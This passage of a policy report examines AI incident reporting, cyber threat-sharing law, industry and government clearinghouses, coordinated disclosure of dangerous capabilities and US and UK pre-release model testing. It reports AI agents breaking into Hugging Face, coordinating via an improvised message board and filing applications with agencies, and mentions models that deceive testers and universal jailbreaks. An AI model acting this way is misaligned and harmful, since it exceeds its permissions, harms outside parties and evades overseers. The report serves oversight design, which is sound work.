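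If federal agencies waive $8 million of that, reporting still costs $12 million, because they cannot waive claims by states or private plaintiffs. California sued OpenAI four days after the November meeting. Reporting would be cheaper than concealment only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $120 million. The October warning set no penalty, and the later relief covers only part of the liability. Real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and the chance of a leak, all of which favour reporting, but the incentive is weakest for incidents that nobody else is likely to find.

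### Alerts between countries

The Medicare breach involved an American company and a foreign government, and an American reporting system would not necessarily help that government. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

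The call sets no deadline, so a developer could wait three months to send an alert and still claim to have kept its promise. It at least puts two of the developers involved in the 2026 incidents in the same arrangement as several governments. It would be more useful if the signatories agreed on what counts as serious and named an office in each country to receive alerts at any hour.

### Whether voluntary disclosure worked

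The argument for voluntary disclosure is that others knew little about the incidents. Hugging Face could not identify the model that had attacked it. The State Department and the Philadelphia police had received what looked like ordinary but useless submissions from the public, and might never have learned that they came from an AI model. The companies disclosed these cases even though no law clearly required it for most of them, and OpenAI published details that could hurt it in court. Where the date of discovery is known, the companies told victims between one day and about two and a half weeks later. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the companies' signatures on the accord as evidence that they were "accepting responsibility".

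The published cases cannot show how many incidents companies noticed and kept to themselves. If developers had found 100 serious incidents and published 20, their record would look good to anyone who did not know about the other 80. The companies also chose when to publish. If OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach well before September, the company decided how long the Australian government waited to hear of it. A legal duty to report incidents would give officials grounds to demand records and punish concealment.

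The dates support a narrower criticism than secrecy, because in the three cases where the time before and after discovery can be separated, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. The reporting laws don't shorten that part of the delay, since their deadlines start at discovery. If Anthropic found the visa applications on September 25, for example, New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by September 28. Even if that report had gone to the State Department, it would have arrived only ten days before the department actually heard, after a wait of about four months.

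Lawmakers could start the reporting deadline when a company should have known of an incident, similar to the "reason to suspect" standard for banks. That would have made OpenAI accountable for the June alarm. It could also lead companies to report every odd alarm in case it later proved important, much as the banks' standard led to over-reporting.

A duty to look for incidents carries less of that risk. If developers had been required to search their agents' records every quarter for contact with outside systems, Anthropic could have found the May visa application by the end of June, before its model filed the other 19. The accord's outside auditors could check that the searches took place and were thorough.

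Officials could also question developers instead of waiting for their reports. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, a government office could have asked each of the few frontier developers to check its systems that day, much as the US Treasury asks banks about a suspect. OpenAI had dealt with a compromised server less than two weeks earlier and would have known where to look.

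## Cyber threat sharing and the clearinghouses modelled on it

An official who wanted to question every frontier developer on the day Hugging Face announced its break-in would have needed a contact at each company and a reason for the company to answer. Cybersecurity has had channels for such contact since the late 1990s, which American companies and agencies use to warn each other of attacks. They are on the second step of the scale of integration, the standing two-way channel. Most plans for sharing warnings about AI borrow from them.

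### Industry centres and the government's feed

In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure, such as banking, electricity and telecommunications, to create centres where companies could pool warnings. These became known as information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The financial sector opened one of the first, FS-ISAC, in 1999. It is a non-profit funded by its members, which include thousands of banks, insurers and payment companies.

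Suppose a bank catches an email carrying new malicious software. Its analysts send FS-ISAC the sender's address, the website the software contacts and a digital fingerprint of the file. The centre compares these with what other members have seen and passes on the warning, without the bank's name if the bank prefers. Other banks add the details to their filters and block the same email. Reports carry a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, that tells recipients how widely they may share them, from red (only the people in the exchange) to clear (anyone). The bank loses little by warning its competitors, because banks compete over loans and fees but all want to stop the same thieves, and it expects their warnings in return.

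CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has run a faster and less personal channel called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), describes how it works. A participant's computers send technical details of an attack in a standard format, and CISA's system distributes them to other participants in close to real time. CISA keeps separate collections for federal agencies, for everyone who signs the terms of use, and for companies with a closer agreement with CISA. Participation is free and voluntary. ISACs can join too, so a warning may reach a small credit union that has never dealt with CISA.

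### What the 2015 act protects

Companies used to worry that sharing such details could get them sued or investigated. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details that help to identify an attack or a security flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a filter rule that blocks one. A company that shares them under the act's rules gets four main protections:

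- Liability: nobody can successfully sue the company for sharing the information, or for monitoring its own systems to find it. To get this protection when sending indicators to the federal government, a company normally has to use the Homeland Security channel.
- Antitrust: competitors may exchange this information to prevent or investigate attacks without breaking competition law.
- Public records: the information is exempt from federal and state disclosure laws.
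- Regulatory use: regulators may not use what the company shared to take action against its lawful activities, though they may draw on it when they write security rules.

In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct bearing on the threat.

The act shields a company from liability for sharing information, but not for the breach itself. If the malicious software had stolen customer records from the Ohio bank, the customers could not sue over the warning to other banks, but they could still sue over the theft. An AI developer would be in the same position. If OpenAI had sent CISA technical details of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the act would not have stopped California from suing over the safeguards that failed.

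### Why companies left the feed

Participation in the government's feed peaked in 2020 and then collapsed, although the legal protections stayed the same. The inspector general's figures include both federal and outside participants:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
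| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general investigated the drop in a September 2024 report. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, volume fell 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency, which the report did not name, stopped taking part. The agency had security concerns about moving data from its own system into the feed. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the departure shrank the federal collection from 9,484,158 indicators in 2021 to 413,834 in 2022.

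The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. The agency stopped promoting the feed in May 2022 without explanation, and dropped plans for an online marketplace that would have advertised it. One major organisation learned of the feed only through its own research. CISA could not say what the feed had cost in 2021 and 2022, but later said it cost about $1 million a month to run.

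The recovery in 2024 depended largely on one cybersecurity company, which joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. If it left, the volume could collapse again. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those ten found the feed useful, but participants who reply are probably more satisfied than the rest.

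Companies can have legal protection and still not share. Suppose a company spends $300 of staff time preparing a good warning, and its lawyers put the expected cost of lawsuits over it at $200. The act removes the $200, but the company still loses $300 by sharing, because it receives the public collection whether or not it contributes. If CISA answered each warning with information about the attacker worth $500 to the company, the company would gain $200 by sharing with the act in place and break even without it.

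Other evidence supports this explanation, though the inspector general did not test it and weak recruitment could account for much of the decline. The Record reports that participants in another CISA partnership complained that it was slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, deals with the problem by requiring its members to contribute intelligence. Britain's taskforce on money laundering gives banks the names of suspects the police are pursuing. A government that wants AI developers to share more than the law requires will also have to offer them something useful in return.

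### Two lapses and an unfinished reporting rule

Congress wrote the 2015 act to expire after ten years. It has since lapsed twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Short extensions in spending bills have kept it in force since then. The latest, in September, moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026.

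A long renewal has support in both parties. In July, the House passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want negotiators to keep that provision. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible Senate committee, has blocked the extension. He wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency, because both are called CISA.

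The lapses offer some evidence of how much the protections matter. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Industry groups say that defenders share quickly only when they are sure of the law. Both could be right, because companies that already have the staff and habits for sharing can continue through a six-week gap, especially when they expect Congress to restore the law. A company still deciding whether to start, as most AI developers would be, has a reason to wait.

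The act also predates the AI systems that people now want to share warnings about. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what is needed, but he would add AI threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a copy. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The act would do little to help companies share a warning that a model can help design a pathogen, because such a warning has nothing to do with an attack on a computer.

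In 2022, Congress created a compulsory system alongside the voluntary one. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, covered companies will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The duty does not begin until CISA finishes the rule defining it. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. The rule was still under review in November, when CISA expanded its voluntary reporting form to collect more detail on attackers' methods (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). California's AI incident law, by contrast, was in force three months after the governor signed it, partly because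 legislators put the definition and the deadline in the statute itself.

### Warnings between AI developers

AI developers have built a small sharing centre of their own through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large developers founded in 2023. The Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot does not include xAI, which signed the White House accord, or any Chinese developer.

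The agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its training, such as a new jailbreak;
- threats, meaning attempts to reach or tamper with a model without permission, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

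A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving its filters, testing its models or planning for incidents. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, Google could train its own model to resist it, but could not use the report to make the model more attractive to customers. This restriction makes it safer for a company to share first. It would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model works cannot forget it when working on products.

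None of this goes to government automatically. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". It says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures. Members do get something in return for sharing, which the public collection of the government's feed does not guarantee. Because there are only six companies, they can also notice if one receives information without sharing any.

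The Forum also argues in its May brief that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, from which all participants learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually compulsory, that tells an authority about a specific event. Incident response is urgent work to contain and repair the damage. In the OpenAI agents case, telling other developers in May about the improvised message board would have been information sharing. The notice to the EU's AI Office after the break-in was an incident report, and taking the compromised server offline was incident response.

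The brief uses these distinctions to argue against some common designs. If telling other companies about a problem can trigger a legal duty to report it, companies will share less with each other. If officials require the cause and a full account of the damage within days, companies will guess. A government can also collect reports without having anyone able to act on them. The EU's Code of Practice handles the problem of early deadlines fairly well, because a company can send a short first report and fill in the rest later.

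The Forum's advice on near misses is easier to dispute. It recommends voluntary channels for minor incidents and early warning signs, because broad reporting duties would flood officials with unimportant reports, as has happened with bank reports. But such warning signs offered the best chance to prevent the Hugging Face attack, and under the Forum's current arrangement only competitors would have received them, if anyone did. The Forum's members also have a commercial interest in narrow reporting duties. As a compromise, companies could be allowed to share near misses without penalty, with a government office among the recipients.

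### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

After interviewing 66 experts from government, industry and research, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a more ambitious channel in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. It would carry evidence of dangerous model abilities, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They call these abilities dual-use capabilities and use the 2023 executive order's definition: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception.

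O'Brien and colleagues model their scheme on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice in software security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, often through a coordinating body, and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it. The scheme applies this practice to AI capabilities instead of software flaws, with three roles. Finders, who may be the developer's own staff or independent researchers, discover the capability. A coordinator, ideally inside government, receives the evidence, judges how serious it is and passes it on to defenders, the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

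An invented case shows how a report would move:

1. On day 0, a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into a type of controller that opens valves in water plants. It succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts on a test rig.
2. On day 1, the developer limits the model to a small team and sends the coordinator the results, a list of who knows about them and a description of how it guards the model's weights.
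3. On day 3, the coordinator rates the report as serious because thousands of plants use the controller. It puts CISA in charge of a working group with the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water, the controller's manufacturer and the government's model testers.
4. By day 10, the testers have tried the same attack with models already on sale. The best succeeds once in 20 attempts, so other developers may catch up within months.
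5. By day 30, the manufacturer has used the developer's model to find the flaws in its own code and has written a patch.
6. By day 90, nearly all plants have installed the patch, and the rest have disconnected the controllers from the internet. The developer releases the model with a filter against such attacks, and the group publishes its findings.

If the developer had released the model on day 60 without telling anyone, and defenders had started patching only then, they would have finished on day 150. For those 90 days, anyone who got past the filter could have attacked the plants. Much of the proposal's value comes from starting this slow work while few people have the model.

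O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. A leaked report could reveal the capability, and stolen weights could give attackers the model. If both happened on day 20 of the example, the coordinator would have to warn every plant at once, before the patch existed, and tell operators to disconnect the controllers.

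The defenders would also have other options. Intelligence agencies could look for foreign groups with the same capability, and the government could tell allies who use the same equipment. Cloud companies could refuse to run a particular model. For a biological capability, the companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening to stop customers from ordering a dangerous pathogen in pieces. In the paper, a developer is also expected to pause a project when no countermeasure is ready, but a coordinator that only forwards reports could not force it to.

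The experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed agreed most clearly that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, as banks do, or too little, if they are unsure that legal protection covers what they send. The paper proposes a common scheme for ranking reports, based on one that security teams already use for software flaws. A ranking helps only if somebody has measured the capability properly, and the paper assumes that good tests exist.

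The proposal also assumed that the compulsory reports under the 2023 order would go to the coordinator, but the order lasted only another seven months. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when they took their cryptography findings to the NSA and CAISI. This improvised arrangement suited two rich companies with good contacts in Washington. A university researcher with a comparable finding would have had more trouble working out whom to tell, and nothing obliged either agency to bring in everyone who could help.

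### The AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the White House's national cyber director, would share warnings about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It fits awkwardly into the existing network because each ISAC normally serves one industry, and AI is used in all of them. A bank whose AI assistant was compromised by a new kind of attack would have reason to tell both FS-ISAC and the AI-ISAC, and the two centres would need to pass reports to each other quickly. The AI-ISAC would also mostly warn users of AI, whereas the coordinator in O'Brien and colleagues' scheme starts with what developers discover about their own models.

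On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a clearinghouse with a narrower task, finding and fixing software flaws with AI. The order, which also dealt with government testing of new models, directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director on the voluntary system. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It was needed because models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software flaws far faster than people can repair them.

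Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes three groups that the clearinghouse should connect. AI companies, or others using their models, search software for flaws. Software companies write patches, and operators of power grids, banks and other critical systems install them. The clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates, decides what is urgent and tries to stop several organisations from scanning the same code.

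Gold Eagle's intake is the main part in operation. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which already handled the disclosure of software flaws for CISA. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials planned to use Mythos and other models to look for flaws. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but it did not say how many companies had joined or which ones. It also did not say how long participants would keep a flaw secret from everyone else, or whether software companies would promise to fix the flaws they learned about.

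Removing duplicates could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 reports describing only 200 separate flaws arrive in a week, and the analysts can examine 40 reports a week. Reading every report would take 25 weeks, but reading one for each flaw would take five. If software also picked out the 40 most dangerous flaws, the analysts could finish those in the first week. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that a clearinghouse like this would have "real value if it is executed well". She also warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few funded analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months.

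Other experts doubted that the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, a security executive, would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the job, and thinks private companies are doing well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have each started projects to coordinate fixes. Moussouris questioned the choice of the Treasury, because researchers have worked with CISA and Carnegie Mellon for decades but have no such relationship with the Treasury. The choice makes some sense, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

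A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because a thief who broke into it could learn how to attack many companies at once. The NSA's part in setting up the clearinghouse may add to participants' worries, because the agency has its own use for unpatched flaws. A rule barring the agencies from using a submitted flaw before its patch was ready would reassure participants, and foreign software companies would probably want it in writing.

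Companies that submit flaws may also take on legal risk. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank reporting its vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could face regulators or lawsuits. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to start with the 2015 act's protections, check whether these fully cover what they do through Gold Eagle, and look for contract terms that could fill any gaps. The act's definition of a threat indicator includes security flaws, so many submissions should qualify for protection. But the act's repeated expiry dates make that protection less reliable for a company planning to take part for years.

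Gold Eagle covers only some of the information a government needs from developers. According to the Wiley Rein note, companies should still report active cyber incidents through the existing channels. A developer could send Gold Eagle the flaws in the water controllers from the invented case, but not the discovery that a model can deceive its testers or help design a pathogen. There is no software maker to patch those problems, so reports of them need a coordinator who can call on biologists, model testers or the intelligence agencies.

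### Antitrust law and the case for an intermediary

Rival developers that warn each other directly have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but courts may treat it as evidence of an agreement, or rule it illegal if it weakens competition. Information about prices, costs and future plans is the riskiest to share.

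In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the details are technical and do not help companies fix prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted these exchanges from antitrust law, but it excludes exchanges about prices, customer lists and "future competitive planning". Most AI safety information, such as a jailbreak or a hacker's internet address, is technical and far from these excluded categories.

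Information about dangerous capabilities is harder to separate from competitive plans. Suppose one developer tells another that its next model can design pathogens, that it will launch in March, and that it would wait until June if the other company did the same. The first statement is a safety warning, the second reveals a launch plan, and the third proposes that two competitors jointly delay their products. A court might accept safety as a justification, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test this. Developers would therefore find it especially hard to promise each other to slow down if their rivals do too, even though that promise would do the most for safety.

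An intermediary can pass on safety information without revealing commercial details such as a rival's launch date. Each developer would tell it everything, and it would tell the others only that some model can design pathogens, how to test for that ability and which safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum does some of this, with legal and technical rules meant to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

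Competitors can still make an illegal agreement when they communicate only through a third party. In 2013 a federal court found that Apple had organised a price agreement among competing book publishers through separate contracts with each. An intermediary that passed launch dates between companies, or arranged a joint delay, could create the same problem. The intermediary therefore has to filter what it receives and leave each company to decide alone how to respond.

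A government intermediary has an advantage here, because it could, for its own reasons, ask each developer to wait, or order it to if the law allowed. Informal approval from officials would not protect an agreement among the companies themselves. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing on the grounds that officials knew of it and acquiesced. Congress could provide stronger protection. The Defense Production Act already contains a procedure that gives companies in a government-approved voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims, subject to official supervision.

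Developers may still prefer the Forum, which they fund and which cannot punish them. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, the federal clearinghouse's success depends on industry's trust. But the Forum cannot patch a water plant, warn an ally or search for foreign hackers. The Forum and the government could work together if the Forum collected technical warnings from its members and passed the serious ones to a government coordinator, with the developer's name removed at first. The coordinator would need the right to ask for the name when a threat was urgent, and developers would have to agree to this before submitting any reports.

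## Government testing of models before release in the United States and Britain

Officials who rely on a written report or a shared warning learn only what a developer has noticed and chosen to pass on. If they can use the model themselves, they may find something the developer missed or played down. Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests frontier models before the public can use them, an arrangement called pre-release access. It is the third step on the scale of integration, and in both countries it depends on agreements that a developer may decline.

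### What testers receive and what they give back

Government testers usually work with a model through an interface like the one business customers use, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. This keeps the developer in control of the model, but the developer may be able to see the testers' questions, which matters when they draw on secret knowledge about weapons or foreign hackers. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's 2026 agreements also allow tests in classified environments.

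Developers frequently give the centre versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. If officials ask the customer version how to make a nerve agent, it refuses, so they can't tell whether it has the knowledge to help. A version without safeguards lets them find out. They can then attack the customer version to see how easily a customer could get past its refusals. They need both results because someone who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards.

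Internal documents save the testers time. Anthropic has given both institutes its safety filters and descriptions of weaknesses it already knew about, so that they could look for new ones.

Testers also need enough time with the model. Suppose it can carry out a certain cyberattack in 5 percent of attempts. If testers try 20 times, there is a 36 percent chance that every attempt fails and they wrongly conclude that the model can't do it. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1 percent. Each attempt at a long attack may take hours of computing, and testers often have to build software tools around a model before it performs at its best. Testers with a month of access could find a dangerous ability that they missed in the first week.

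The developer gets private feedback in return. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first American agreements, from 2024. Under these agreements, the centre planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with the British institute. The companies decided whether to act on the suggestions.

The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The two institutes still published some results. In December 2024 they described a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. In the American team's test, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. The published results showed that hacking ability was improving, but not whether OpenAI changed anything because of the test.

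### Britain's AI Security Institute

In June 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. That November, at the first international AI safety summit, governments and leading companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute to do this testing for Britain.

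The promises did not specify when developers would give access or how much. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and then worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded version and OpenAI's o1.

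The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 and focused it on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crime. UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but it can afford specialists and computing power. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's.

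UK AISI also publishes more about what it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they attacked, but finding them was getting harder. It took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In April 2026 the institute reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no defenders, so the result does not prove that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

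### The American centre and its five agreements

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after the 2023 executive order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. Wang and colleagues gave the two companies credit for these agreements when they checked the White House pledges.

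The Trump administration kept the arrangement but changed its purpose. NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be the industry's main government contact for testing. The centre now concentrates on national security and on comparing American models with foreign ones.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match its new instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, which gives the small centre access to nuclear and biological expertise it could not afford to hire.

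Five agreements cover most of the leading American developers, but not Meta. The total of 40 is harder to interpret because it counts a quick check of a minor update the same as a month of work on a new model, and because NIST did not say how often a company fixed something as a result of the testing.

### How Claude Mythos led to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier models. The company let a limited group of organisations use it first, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. No federal rule required the next developer of such a model to take similar precautions.

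*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that Mythos triggered Executive Order 14409. A May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. President Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien of the Associated Press reports. He signed the order less than two weeks later, on June 2, with a limit of 30 days.

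The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be on a classified test of hacking ability to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
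4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone on November 1. The government could start testing on September 1, two months before the public launch. It could have started on July 3 under the May draft, or on September 17 under the industry's preferred limit. This staged release resembles Anthropic's earlier release of Mythos, with government testing added as the first stage.

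The order gives the leading role to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department, but the order does not mention CAISI, which NIST had called the industry's "primary point of contact" a month earlier. The NSA is well suited to judging hacking ability, since it hacks foreign networks. It is a less obvious choice for judging other dangers, which the order's test doesn't measure. A model excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, which are not limited to cyberattacks.

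### How voluntary the testing is

The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval for AI models. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that to impose either requirement, the administration would have needed an existing law, which the order does not cite, or a new one from Congress.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, the whole public lost access to the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon. It objects that the decision was not based on a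 formal testing process or an agreed threshold, and that export law was not designed for this purpose.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two weeks later. At the government's request, it first limited the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch.

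A company that has seen a competitor lose its product has a strong reason to accept the next request. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the system a licensing regime in all but name. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says events confirmed its prediction of "de facto involuntary" licensing.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but it does not show that the government was wrong about the models. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of rules. Under a licensing law, a company would normally know what standard it has to meet and could challenge a refusal in court. Anthropic had been in a separate legal fight with the Defense Department since February,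 so outsiders could not easily tell a security decision from a punishment.

### The framework that stayed unpublished

The administration finished the detailed framework for voluntary access by its August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials reviewed the framework with those three and other companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, leaving uninvited developers and allied governments to guess at its contents.

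Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the meetings, reports these terms:

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
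- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, not just one agency.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Tests of such a version better reflect what customers will get, since an early one may change a great deal before launch. But a developer has less time to fix a problem found in a nearly finished model, and its own staff may already have been using similar versions for months.

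The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on. Protect Democracy had received 132 pages of records by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shared the first of them and described the revelation as "very" partial.

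The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms that companies accept when they join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal basis for both programmes. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite the agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the official index lists 30 documents totalling 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and is dated July 31.

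The government cited three exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects what other laws keep secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged material such as internal advice. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because The Next Web had reported in August that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. That report may have been wrong, or officials may have classified some of the text later. Exemption 5 looks weak for a finished policy because courts generally let agencies protect the discussion that leads to a decision, but not the rules they adopt. Officials had also already gone through these rules with private companies.

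### Changes at the American centre

The American testing centre lost much of its standing while the security agencies took the lead. The Associated Press reports that its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and that a replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

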